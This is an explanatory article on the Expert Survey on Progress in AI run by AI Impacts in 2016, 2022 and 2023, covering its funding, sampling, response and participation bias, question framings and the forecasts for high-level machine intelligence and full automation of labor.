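# The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2016 to 2023

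## What is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a survey of researchers who publish in leading artificial intelligence conferences and journals. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions each time. Many of the questions are about when machines will be able to fold laundry, drive a truck, write a best-selling novel or replace a surgeon, and when they will outperform people at everything. Others are about how good or bad it would be for humanity if machines did outperform people at everything, and how much priority society should give to AI safety research.

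Researchers have been asking experts when machines will match people since at least 1972. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 such surveys and notes that they defined the event in different ways, which makes the older results hard to compare. If one group of experts predicts 2040, and a few years later another group given a slightly harder definition predicts 2055, we can't tell whether expert opinion changed or the new definition explains the later date.

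ESPAI is useful mainly because AI Impacts kept the questions nearly the same from one survey to the next, which makes the series fairly good for detecting changes of opinion. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, described that year's survey as being as similar to the 2016 one as was practical, apart from a couple of new questions too interesting to leave out. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those in both earlier surveys. This consistency doesn't show whether the opinions are right, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

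### AI Impacts and its collaborators

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. Its stated aim is to better understand the likely effects of human-level AI, and it writes for researchers, philanthropists and policy-makers. Besides the survey, it maintains a wiki on questions such as how suddenly AI might advance once it is near human level. Grace, whose background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, is the lead researcher. She has led every edition of the survey, as she writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

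Her collaborators changed from edition to edition. In 2016 she and John Salvatier, both of AI Impacts, worked with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), two years after the last answers came in. AI Impacts' web page *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) has fuller tables and some questions that the article leaves out.

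Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the 2022 edition, and Zach Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Salvatier analysed the data. They closed the survey on 3 August and published a web report, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the next day. The report was preliminary and had no combined forecast for the automation of all occupations, one of the survey's two central questions, because the team had not yet analysed those answers. Grace later called the write-up terse and thought that thin descriptions of the method had perhaps helped misunderstandings to spread. A journal article covering the 2022 edition appeared only in October 2025, so the newspapers and magazines that cited the survey in 2023, including *The New York Times* and *The Economist*, were relying on the web report.

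For the 2023 edition, Grace and Weinstein-Raun worked with Harlan Stewart, Stephen Thomas and Richard Korzekwa of AI Impacts, Julia Fabienne Sandkühler of the psychology department at the University of Bonn, and Jan Brauner, a computer scientist at Oxford. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presented the results as a preprint three months after the survey closed. The 2025 journal article has the same title but reports on 2022 and 2023 together, and it adds Stein-Perlman and Salvatier, who had both worked on the 2022 data, as authors.

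| Edition | Answers collected | Respondents | Main publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 352 | Grace and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), July 2018 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | Web report by AI Impacts, August 2022; Grace and colleagues, JAIR, October 2025 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | Preprint by Grace and colleagues, January 2024; Grace and colleagues, JAIR, October 2025 |

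A fourth edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, surveyed researchers in December 2024 and came out in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

### Who paid

In the article on the 2016 edition, Grace and colleagues thank three organisations for supporting the work: the Future of Humanity Institute, where three of the five authors worked; the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies; and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that later shortened its name to Open Philanthropy. They do not say how much each organisation contributed, and "supporting" may cover salaries and office space as well as grants.

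The funding of the next two editions is better documented. In their article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues write that the research was funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports projects on humanity's long-term survival. In 2022, AI Impacts had also expected money from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund encouraged the project, but FTX went bankrupt that November, three months after the survey closed, and AI Impacts never received the money.

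Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists an August 2023 grant of $345,000, which Open Philanthropy had recommended. This is the amount on record after a revision in March 2024. If all of it went into the 2023 edition, it comes to about $124 per respondent. AI Impacts paid people to take part, which makes that amount more reasonable.

The survey's funders and hosts are not neutral about the subject. Open Philanthropy places the grant in its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and AI Impacts is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has argued for many years that such risks are severe. It is reasonable to ask whether this biased the results, which could have happened through a leading question, a skewed invitation list or a choice made in the analysis. Outsiders can check for much of this because the team has released the full set of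 questions and the anonymised answers for 2022 and 2023. However, those files cannot show how the people who ignored the invitation would have answered.

### High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor

The most quoted forecasts in the series are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the survey's wording, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." If people remain better or cheaper at even one task, such as rewiring an old house, HLMI has not arrived.

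AI Impacts softened the definition of HLMI with two instructions to respondents. In one, it asked them to ignore any part of a task "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. A machine might weigh evidence better than any juror and still not qualify for a jury because it is not a person, and AI Impacts did not want such cases to delay HLMI indefinitely.

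The other instruction is "Think feasibility, not adoption." Suppose a machine could drive a school bus more safely than any driver and for less money, but parents want a human at the wheel, so the driver keeps her job. For the purposes of the survey, machines can do the task. A date for HLMI is therefore not a date for mass unemployment. Law, habit, the cost of replacement and distrust could keep people at work for decades after HLMI, and a respondent who expects this could still give an early date.

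The 2018 article by Grace and colleagues includes only the first sentence of the definition, but the web page on the 2016 edition has the full text that respondents saw, including the lines about the jury and feasibility. The 2022 web report has the same text word for word, so a change in the forecast between those two editions cannot come from a change in the definition.

The 2016 team consulted all earlier surveys of AI experts and adapted its definition from the one in a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and her co-authors asked about machines that could do all tasks better and more cheaply than humans. They set a higher standard partly because they feared, as AI Impacts explains, that people had taken the older wording to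 mean a fairly low level of performance. Because of the higher standard, ESPAI dates should be later than those of earlier surveys even if the experts in both hold the same beliefs about the technology.

AI Impacts asked a smaller group of respondents a closely related question about the full automation of labor (FAOL). In this question, an occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL is the point at which this holds for every occupation. The instructions about juries and feasibility apply here too, so FAOL can be reached before anyone has built the machines, as long as someone could build them.

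In principle, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task would also beat them at every occupation. The reverse need not hold, because people do many tasks that are not part of any job. Respondents nevertheless put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI in all three editions, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. The survey data therefore contain two very different answers to "when will AI outperform humans?", and any date quoted from them needs the name of the question attached.

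The definition is also the main reason the series excludes a survey from late 2019. Zhang and colleagues surveyed a similar population, and two of them had worked on the 2016 edition, but they reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. They asked most of their respondents about machines that perform over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That target is easier and has no condition about cost, so AI Impacts treats much of their data as not directly comparable with its own. The exception is a small panel of 2016 respondents, who received the old wording again.

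### The 50% year

Reports on the survey usually reduce its forecast to a date, such as 2047 for HLMI in the 2023 edition. This date is a 50% year, meaning the year by which the aggregate forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, then average the curves of all respondents to get the aggregate forecast, F(t), which is the probability that HLMI has arrived by year t. F(t) rises from near 0 towards 1 over time. The 10% and 50% years are the years in which F(t) reaches 0.1 and 0.5.

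A 50% year is the year by which an event is forecast to have an even chance of having happened, not the year in which the experts expect it to happen. In the 2023 edition, the curve for HLMI passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. It rises 40 percentage points in 20 years, so the chance that HLMI arrives in any particular year of that period is only about 2% on average. The other half of the probability lies after 2047, some of it very long after. If 2048 began without HLMI, that would not show that the forecast was wrong, since the forecast chance of that outcome was 50%. A fairer test would be to take a large set of milestones whose 50% years have passed and check whether roughly half have happened.

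For the HLMI forecast, respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." Someone who thinks a world war might well halt research for a generation would presumably give later dates without this assumption.

Because the editions were run in different years, comparing them also requires the waiting time, which is the number of years from the survey to the 50% year. For HLMI in 2023, the waiting time was 24 years. If two editions six years apart both gave 2060, respondents to the later edition would expect a wait six years shorter.

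## Who was invited, and who answered?

The aggregate forecast averages the participants' answers, so it depends on who took part. For each edition, AI Impacts listed researchers who had published at certain venues in the previous year, looked for their e-mail addresses and wrote to them individually. It did not choose experts by reputation or post an open link. The list from which a survey team draws the people it invites is called a sampling frame.

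| Edition | Sampling frame | Contacted | Answered | Response rate | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | Not stated |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 73% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 20,066, of whom 18,459 had working addresses | 2,778 | 15% | 95% |

### 2016: two machine learning conferences

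For the 2016 edition, Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in 2015 at either of two leading machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, then abbreviated NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The team worried that researchers with strong views would be more likely to respond, so they kept the survey to about 12 minutes, promised confidentiality and left the survey's content and goals out of the invitation.

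Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 399 authors who had not answered and compared them with respondents. The two groups came from similar parts of the world, but the non-respondents were more established. They had 4,528 citations on average, against 2,741 for respondents, and 11.1 years in the field, against 8.6. Women made up 10% of non-respondents and 5% of respondents. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, which seems an understatement for the citations. Neither citation count nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, so the shortage of senior people probably had little effect on the forecast. The comparison also includes 406 respondents, 54 more than the 352 reported to have answered, and Grace and colleagues do not explain the difference.

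### 2022: half of a much longer list

The 2022 edition used the same two conferences. Another team was preparing a survey of the same people, so AI Impacts split all the 2021 authors at random between the two projects. It found addresses in the papers, other public data and the records of earlier surveys. A random half should hold the same mix of opinions as the whole list, and the only drawback of halving it is a smaller sample.

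Even this half was more than two and a half times as long as the whole 2016 list, because the conferences had grown. If everyone on the 2016 list had still been publishing there in 2021, they would have made up only about a fifth of the authors. The two editions therefore drew mostly on different people from the same venues. AI Impacts gave those who had taken the 2016 survey, or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the same questions as before, plus a few extra ones, so that it could compare the same people's answers over time.

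AI Impacts described the survey on its welcome page as "a study of progress in artificial intelligence" that would take around 15 minutes, and promised to keep the answers anonymous. Of the 738 people who began answering, 536 finished. The loss of the other 202 is a weakness of this edition. Some people may leave a survey because they dislike where its questions are heading, leaving a more sympathetic group to answer the later questions.

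Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that drop-outs could hardly have biased the results, but her figures are from 2023, when 95% finished. The argument is much weaker for 2022, when 27% left early. Grace and colleagues report both completion rates but don't explain why they differ so much.

### 2023: six venues

In 2023 the team widened the survey to people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. Besides NeurIPS and ICML, these were the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). The four new venues brought in a wider range of specialties. Of the people who opened the survey, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their forecasts were much like everyone else's.

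For the 2023 survey, the team collected about 21,800 names and found addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, which left 18,459. The 2,778 people who responded were 15% of those with working addresses and about 13% of all the names. AI Impacts does not say whether its count of 4,271 for 2022 includes addresses that failed, so the fall in the response rate from 17% to 15% may be partly a difference in counting. The 2023 survey counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, and "finished" appears to mean that the person saw the last question.

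The team announced the survey by e-mail in early October, invited questions and discussed concerns with people who wrote back. Most researchers received the invitation on 15 October and reminders on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd. A smaller pilot group received invitations four days before the others and got five reminders. The survey closed on 24 October.

As in 2016, the organisers kept the invitation vague on purpose. It gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk or extinction. It included links to past surveys and some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could find out more, and others would have remembered the press coverage of the 2022 edition. Grace reports in AI Impacts' FAQ that the team got similar response rates with different logos and affiliations, which is some evidence that recognition had little effect.

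The vague wording of the invitation probably limited self-selection more in the answers about risk than in the answers about timing. The invitation showed that the survey was about predicting AI progress, but not that it covered AI risk. People who thought such predictions were a waste of time could therefore have declined for that reason. If they also tend to expect HLMI late, their absence would make the aggregate forecast too early.

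Dislike of particular questions can explain only a small part of the non-response in 2023, because most of the people invited never opened the survey. Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened it, out of 18,459 with working addresses. The other 15,000 or more had seen at most the e-mails. Of those who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could have read no further than the third page, where human extinction first came up, because the software required an answer before they could continue.

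### What respondents were paid

Researchers were offered money to complete the 2016 survey, but the amount is unclear. Grace and colleagues mention only "a financial reward for completing the survey", and AI Impacts gives no amount on its web page about that survey.

The record for 2022 is worse, because the AI Impacts report contains nothing about payment. The best clue is a remark Grace made in January 2024, in the discussion under her forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024). A reader had suggested offering people $100, and she replied that the team had tried this "last year" and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". "Last year" would literally mean 2023, but the payment test in that edition compared $50 with nothing, so she probably meant 2022. She gave no figures, and it is unclear how many people received the offer.

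In 2023 the team ran an experiment to test how payment affected the response rate. They put all 20,066 addresses in random order, then offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. Because chance decided who was in each group, any large difference in response should be due to the money. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, though AI Impacts does not publish the two rates. After four days the team decided to pay everyone, including the people in the unpaid group.

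Depending on their country, respondents could take the $50 as a gift card or a prepaid Mastercard, or donate it to one of 15 charities. The median respondent took about 16 minutes, so the pay was nearly $190 an hour. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace puts the total at around $100,000.

The $50 payment was meant to attract people with no particular interest in the subject, as well as enthusiasts. But payment can also bias the sample, because $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid company researcher. Paul Christiano, the co-founder of AI Impacts, commented under Grace's post that payment reduces how much people's opinions affect who responds, but makes academics and junior staff more likely to answer.

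### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

A response rate of 15% is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. This shows that the team recruited competently, but the 15% who answered may still think differently from the 85% who didn't, and critics of the survey have emphasized this possibility.

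The team drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from the 2023 edition to look for participation bias, the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who don't. They used public information and some guesswork to work out each person's gender, region, citation count and PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

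The table lists the main differences. The team compared some groups with non-respondents and others with the base rate, which is the response rate among everyone contacted. The last column converts both comparisons into approximate response rates.

| Group | Finding in 2023 | Approximate response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contacted | | 15% |
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | 10% |
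| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | 10% |
| People with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely to answer as the base rate | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to answer as the base rate | 13% |

These differences would bias the forecast only if the groups also held different opinions. Grace and colleagues found no statistically significant link between most of these characteristics and respondents' beliefs about HLMI. Women gave less extreme answers about whether HLMI's effects would be good or bad, but they were only about one in ten of the people contacted, so raising their share of the responses to match would not change the averages much.

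Region matters more for the timing forecast. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did, and they made up 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and whose region was known. If they were 84% as likely to answer as others on the list, their share should have been about 46%. By a rough calculation, raising their share to that level would make the 50% year a little under a year earlier.

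This kind of check can detect differences in background, but not differences in opinion between people with the same background. For example, two men might both have begun a PhD in Germany in 2017, have 300 citations each and work at universities. One thinks AI is about to change everything and takes the survey, while the other finds the hype tiresome and deletes the email. If this happened thousands of times, respondents and non-respondents would look identical in the comparison, but the forecast would still be too early.

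A simple formula gives the size of the possible error. Suppose a share *s* of respondents hold some view, and people with that view are *k* times as likely to answer as people without it. The true share among everyone invited is then

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

If half of the respondents expect HLMI within 20 years, and people who expect this are one and a half times as likely to answer as those who don't, the true share among everyone invited is 40%. If they are three times as likely, it is 25%.

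Nobody has measured *k* for any opinion in the survey. Christiano guessed at it in the discussion under Grace's post, using the roughly 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. He thought a factor of three, which would put the true figure at about 20%, was implausibly large, and he would have been surprised by a factor of two. The biggest differences between demographic groups were a factor of about 1.5, and an effect of that size from opinion, in either direction, would put the true figure between 30% and 50%. His reasoning seems sensible to the extent that opinions about AI are only loosely connected with willingness to answer a survey, but it is still a guess by someone with ties to the project.

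Respondents were also asked in 2023 how much they had previously thought about when HLMI would be developed, and only 7.6% answered "a great deal". Grace and colleagues take this, along with a similar figure for social impacts, to mean that people with an ideological stake in the future of AI cannot have been a large part of the sample. That is a fair conclusion about committed enthusiasts, but people can hold firm opinions without choosing the top answer. In 2016, 8% chose "a great deal" on the same question and another 31% chose "a lot". Without answers from non-respondents, it is also impossible to say whether 7.6% is higher than the share among everyone invited.

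Grace thinks AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. She writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that a handful of people contacted the team to make sure their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. She also knows of a few researchers who didn't take part because of their opinions. Going by a tiny informal poll, such people could be about 10% of non-respondents, but she doubts that figure.

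A better test would be to take a small random sample of the list and try very hard to get nearly all of them to answer. If their forecasts matched the main survey's, participation bias would be a much smaller worry. The reader who suggested paying $100 had something like this in mind, and Christiano agreed that it could be a good way to measure the bias. But if the larger payment really had no effect on the response rate, the team would need another way to persuade people.

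### Whom the survey represents

Even if every author on the list had answered, the survey would represent only people who publish at certain academic venues, a narrower group than "AI experts". A doctoral student with one co-authored paper counts as much as a professor who has led the field for decades. Respondents in 2023 had spent a median of five years in their area of AI. The list also covers only one year of publications, so it favours people who publish often.

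The list includes company researchers who publish at these six venues. In 2016, 21% of respondents worked in industry and 82% in academia, with some in both. The list omits economists, chip designers, policy specialists and professional forecasters unless they have co-authored a paper at one of the venues. It also omits laboratory staff who build the most advanced systems but don't publish there. Some of these staff may know about results that academics have not seen yet, but they may also have financial reasons to be optimistic about their own products, so their forecasts would not necessarily be better.

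Grace and colleagues recognised in 2018 that their two conferences represented machine learning better than AI as a whole. To see how much this mattered, they compared their results with a 2017 survey in which the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked a broader range of specialists an almost identical question about HLMI. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine learning researchers. This gap of four to eight years is small given how widely individual answers vary, which suggests that the choice of research field made little difference to the timing forecasts. Grace and her co-authors note that the groups could still disagree on other topics.

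## What were the researchers asked?

The 2022 questionnaire fills 42 printed pages, far more than anyone could answer in the 15 minutes or so that AI Impacts mentioned on the welcome page. The survey software gave each person a random selection of the questions, which let the team cover many subjects in a short survey.

The published copies don't fully record how the software selected questions. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains only part of the randomisation logic, and AI Impacts notes that the 2022 copy omits the routing entirely. Most of the selection process is still easy to work out, because alternative blocks of questions have the same step number and the team has published how many people answered each question.

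### One respondent's route through the survey

At the step headed "1 of 7" in the 2022 survey, each researcher got questions about the date of either HLMI or FAOL, but not both. Researchers were more likely to get the HLMI questions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, a ratio of a little over two to one, and the 2022 ratio was about the same. Answering the FAOL version took 18 numbers and the name of an occupation, compared with three numbers for HLMI, so giving the FAOL version to fewer people kept the average survey shorter.

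The software also selected, with equal odds, one of two ways to ask each researcher about dates. It used the same one throughout because the team thought switching would be confusing.

The table shows the steps she would have gone through. The step numbers come from the 2022 questionnaire, and the counts come from the 2023 survey, which had many more respondents.

| Step | Subject | What one respondent got | Answers in 2023 |
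|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date of HLMI or FAOL | One of the two | 1,714 and 774 |
| 2 | Speed of progress after HLMI | One of three questions | 282 to 299 each |
| 3 | Long-run value of HLMI | The same question as everyone else | 2,704 |
| 4 | Causes of AI progress, progress in one's own area, or other people's views | Apparently one of three blocks | 671 on other people's views |
| 5 | Narrow tasks | Four tasks | About 250 each |
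| 6 | Stuart Russell's argument, or the priority of safety research | One of the two | About 1,320 and 1,329 |
| No number | Human extinction | One question | 655 to 1,321 each |
| 7 | Background | The same questions as everyone else | Varies |

Giving respondents only four of the 32 tasks on the 2022 list saved them time. Each task needed three numbers, so they had to give 12 numbers instead of 96.

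This design is also why most questions have far fewer answers than the survey had respondents. In the 2023 survey, 299 people answered one of the questions about the speed of progress, and almost all of the other 2,479 respondents never saw it. Grace and colleagues report that, excluding background and free-text questions, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The question people skipped most often, about automating the job of AI researcher, still had a 90% response rate among those who saw it.

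Respondents were assigned questions at random, so the people who answered a given question should be a fair cross-section of all respondents. But having fewer answers to each question makes the results less precise. If about half of a group gives some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly 2 percentage points for 2,704 people, 6 points for 299 and 8 points for 149, the number who answered one of the extinction questions in 2022. Small differences between editions are therefore not worth much attention on questions with few answers.

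### Two ways of asking for a date

Every question about the date of a milestone came in two versions. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the HLMI question was "How many years until you expect: a 10% probability of HLMI existing?", repeated for 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, respondents gave the percentage chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

For someone with a settled view, the choice of framing should make no difference. Write *F*(*t*) for the probability she gives to HLMI existing within *t* years. The fixed-years framing asks for the height of this curve at three dates:

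*F*(10), *F*(20) and *F*(40).

The fixed-probabilities framing asks for the dates at which the curve reaches three heights, that is, for the values of *t* at which

*F*(*t*) = 0.1, *F*(*t*) = 0.5 and *F*(*t*) = 0.9.

A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years should write "40 years" in one version of the question and "50%" in the other.

Respondents did not behave like this. AI Impacts published the 2016 median answers for both framings, and a few of them show the pattern.

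| Milestone (2016 survey) | Fixed-probabilities: median wait for a 50% chance | Fixed-years: median chance by a given date |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 years | 50% within 10 years |
| High-school history essay | 7 years | 25% within 10 years |
| Surgeon | 30 years | 50% within 50 years |
| HLMI | 40 years | 30% within 40 years |
| AI researcher | 50 years | 10% within 50 years |

The two groups agreed about truck drivers at the 50% mark, but the fixed-years group gave a 75% chance within 20 years, while the other group gave 90%. For the job of AI researcher, one group gave a 50% chance and the other gave 10% for the same date.

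The effect appeared again in 2023, in a much larger sample. Grace and colleagues found that the aggregate forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years among the 875 people given the fixed-probabilities framing, and after 34 years among the 837 given the fixed-years framing. Because the framing was assigned at random, the wording must account for nearly all of this difference.

The team had seen the same effect before the first survey, when it tested the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. So the effect is not limited to AI researchers. Grace and colleagues noted in 2018 that psychologists had documented it too, but that the psychological research gave no clear guidance on which framing leads to more accurate predictions. Earlier surveys about human-level AI had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting tended to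 use fixed years. The team used both framings and averaged the results.

One plausible reason for the difference is that the fixed-probabilities version makes people name a date even for something they can barely imagine, and they may pick one within a familiar span of time. In the fixed-years version they can write 0% or 1%. The 2016 answers about AI researchers fit this explanation, since the median chance was 0% within 10 years and 1% within 20. The fixed-years version can also hide differences between forecasts for tasks that might be only a few years away. Its earliest date is 10 years ahead, so someone who expects a task to be feasible in two years and someone who expects it in five may both write 95%.

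The choice of framing matters a lot to anyone who wants to use the date itself. With one framing alone, the headline HLMI forecast for 2023 would have been 2040, and with the other it would have been 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. Those two editions can still be compared, because both used the two framings in equal shares and the bias should be about the same in each.

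In the fixed-years version, the last date is 40 years ahead for HLMI and 50 years ahead for tasks and occupations. AI Impacts describes the difference as a typo in the 2016 survey. The team kept it in 2022 and 2023 because correcting it would have made the HLMI forecast, the most quoted in the series, harder to compare with the 2016 one. The 2018 article gives the three dates as 10, 25 and 50 years, but the 2016 results use 20 rather than 25, so the 25 looks like another mistake.

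### How the HLMI and FAOL questions differ

The definitions of HLMI and FAOL are very similar, but the questions about them were asked in quite different contexts. People in the HLMI group read a definition and went straight to the three numbers. People in the FAOL group first had to say when four present-day occupations would be fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and gave dates or probabilities for that as well. They were asked about all occupations only after answering these questions.

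This order probably affected the answers. Someone who has just said that the hardest job to automate is a century away can hardly say that all jobs will be automatable in 40 years. In 2016 the median wait for a 50% chance was 100 years for the occupation people had named themselves and 90 years for FAOL. In the fixed-years framing, the median chances within 50 years were 3.5% and 3%, respectively. It looks as if many respondents roughly copied their date for the last occupation into the FAOL question. The HLMI group had no such exercise, though some of them may have thought on their own of tasks that are just as hard to automate.

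Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that people named in 2023 using the categories of O*NET, an American database of occupations. The largest group was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment, sports and media with 39. Many AI researchers seem to think that jobs like theirs will be among the last to be automated. They may be right, since research could be very hard to automate, but they had also just answered a question about AI researchers, which would have brought such jobs to mind.

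The other difference is that the FAOL questions left out the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain some of the gap of more than sixty years between the two forecasts, but respondents would have to be very pessimistic about the coming century for it to explain much of the gap.

### The narrow tasks

The tasks at step 5 are more concrete. They include beating the best human players at new levels of the game Angry Birds, transcribing accented speech in a noisy room, assembling any LEGO set from its instructions and writing a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. AI Impacts wrote 32 tasks for 2016 and repeated them all in the later editions, whether or not its researchers thought AI had already done them.

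Respondents were to count one of these tasks as feasible if at least one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, even if no laboratory would want to. If no company cares about building a robot that can win a five-kilometre race through city streets, for example, the task could be feasible for years without anyone seeing such a robot. This makes some of the forecasts hard to check, because the absence of a demonstration doesn't prove that the task was infeasible.

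The test is also easier to pass than the one for occupations, which requires machines to be better and cheaper than human workers. If a system could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant, the task would count as feasible even if no shop could afford the system. AI Impacts also warns about comparing dates across the two sets, because an occupation includes every task in the job and so should come later than a single task with a similar name. Its 2016 timeline shows a much later date for "AI researcher", an occupation, than for "math research", a task, but this doesn't mean respondents thought AI research was harder than mathematics.

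Some tasks come with a note on the state of the art, and keeping the old wording left some of these notes out of date. The team slightly reworded the notes on Atari games and sorting to refer to earlier systems, but left the others as they were in 2016. In 2023, respondents who got the task of recognising an object after seeing one picture of it still read that "currently" deep networks often need hundreds of examples, with a reference to a 2015 paper. The note on LEGO cites work from 2016. Most respondents were not specialists in the four tasks they got, so an outdated note may have made some of them more cautious.

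### Progress, risk and safety

At step 2, respondents considered what would happen once HLMI existed. In one version, they read an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in under five years. They then said how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. In another version, they estimated the chance that progress would speed up dramatically within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. In the third, they estimated the chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions over the same periods.

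Step 3 was about the long-run value of HLMI. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The scale is balanced, with a strong example at each end. Everyone got this question, and it was the only one in the 2023 survey that people could not skip.

One of the blocks at step 4 was about past rates of progress. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest and estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered since they started. They also said whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of that time. The economist Robin Hanson had used this approach before, and it gives a third, indirect way to estimate when AI will reach human level. If someone has worked in an area for five years and thinks it has covered a fifth of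 the distance in that time, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. The weakness is that nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do everything. Some areas are also defined by a method, such as reinforcement learning, and AI might reach human level without that method ever doing so.

In another block, respondents estimated what percentage of the past decade's progress would have been lost with half as many researchers, half as much funding or half as much progress in algorithms. Two further questions did the same for training data and the falling cost of computing. Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some respondents misunderstood the questions. Someone who thought that 80% of the progress would have happened anyway should have written 20%, but could well have written 80%.

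The third block at step 4 contained questions about how much respondents disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, and how much people's worries about AI risk were due to misunderstandings of AI research.

The safety questions at step 6 came in two blocks. One included a summary by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, of why very capable AI might be dangerous. He argued that a system pursuing an objective will often push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme, so "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Respondents then rated how important this problem is, how valuable it is to work on it today and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI. They read no argument against Russell's, which may have made some of them more likely to agree. The question about misunderstandings is slanted the other way, since it encourages people to attribute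 such worries to ignorance.

In the other block, researchers read a definition of AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, along with some examples. They were then asked whether society should prioritize it more or less than it currently does.

### What changed between editions

Grace added a couple of new questions in 2022, which appear to be the two about extinction. In 2016, extinction appeared only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Others gave the probability of the same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so its probability can't be higher.

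The question about computing costs also changed slightly. In the 2016 version, costs had fallen by a factor of 20 "over the last 10 years", according to AI Impacts. The 2022 version has "over the last n years", which looks like a blank that someone forgot to fill in. This may have added to the confusion about that set of questions.

The 2023 edition changed more. It had seven new tasks, which brought the total to 39:

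- build a website that can handle payments
- fine-tune an open-source language model
- find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project
- replicate a published machine learning study
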